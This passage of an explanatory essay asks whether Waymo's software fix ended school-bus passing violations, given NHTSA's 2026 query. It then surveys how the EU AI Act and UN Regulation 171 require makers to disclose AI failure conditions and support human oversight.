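In November 2026 NHTSA began a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

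This is good evidence that the correction did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the correction had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the correction and the query. If the incidents were split evenly between those two periods, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 80%. If the later incidents all happened by March, an even split would mean the rate only halved. Fleet size and school holidays also affect the comparison. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders can't work out the rate. A recall query is also not a finding that a fix has failed.

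### What the law requires makers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on failure conditions. Article 13 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. Makers of these systems must supply instructions that state how accurate the systems are and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the systems perform for particular groups of people. Makers therefore have to disclose something about conditional reliability as well as overall reliability.

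Article 14 requires the system's makers to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The two articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

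For cars, United Nations Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers must inform drivers about a system's limits and avoid misleading them about what it can do. They must also monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events to the authorities. The system itself must alert the driver when it detects that it has exceeded its limits. The regulation does not cover driverless robotaxis, and the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

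Both sets of rules leave gaps. Article 13 directs information to the organisation that uses the system, so the manual could describe a weakness in fog without the operator learning of it. The Act separately requires that organisation to give oversight to people with suitable training, but does not require it to test whether they can predict the system's errors. Makers also cannot disclose a weakness they have not discovered, so Waymo could not have warned anyone in August 2025 about a fault that its engineers identified in October.

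A duty to disclose failure conditions does not show that disclosure prevents accidents. In most of the experiments that warned people about automation, the warnings changed trust more than performance. Disclosure might still help, for instance by forcing makers to look for failure conditions or by giving investigators a record of what a company knew. To test whether disclosure makes operators safer, researchers could give some operators the maker's list of failure conditions and others only general instructions, then compare how often each group catches the listed failures.
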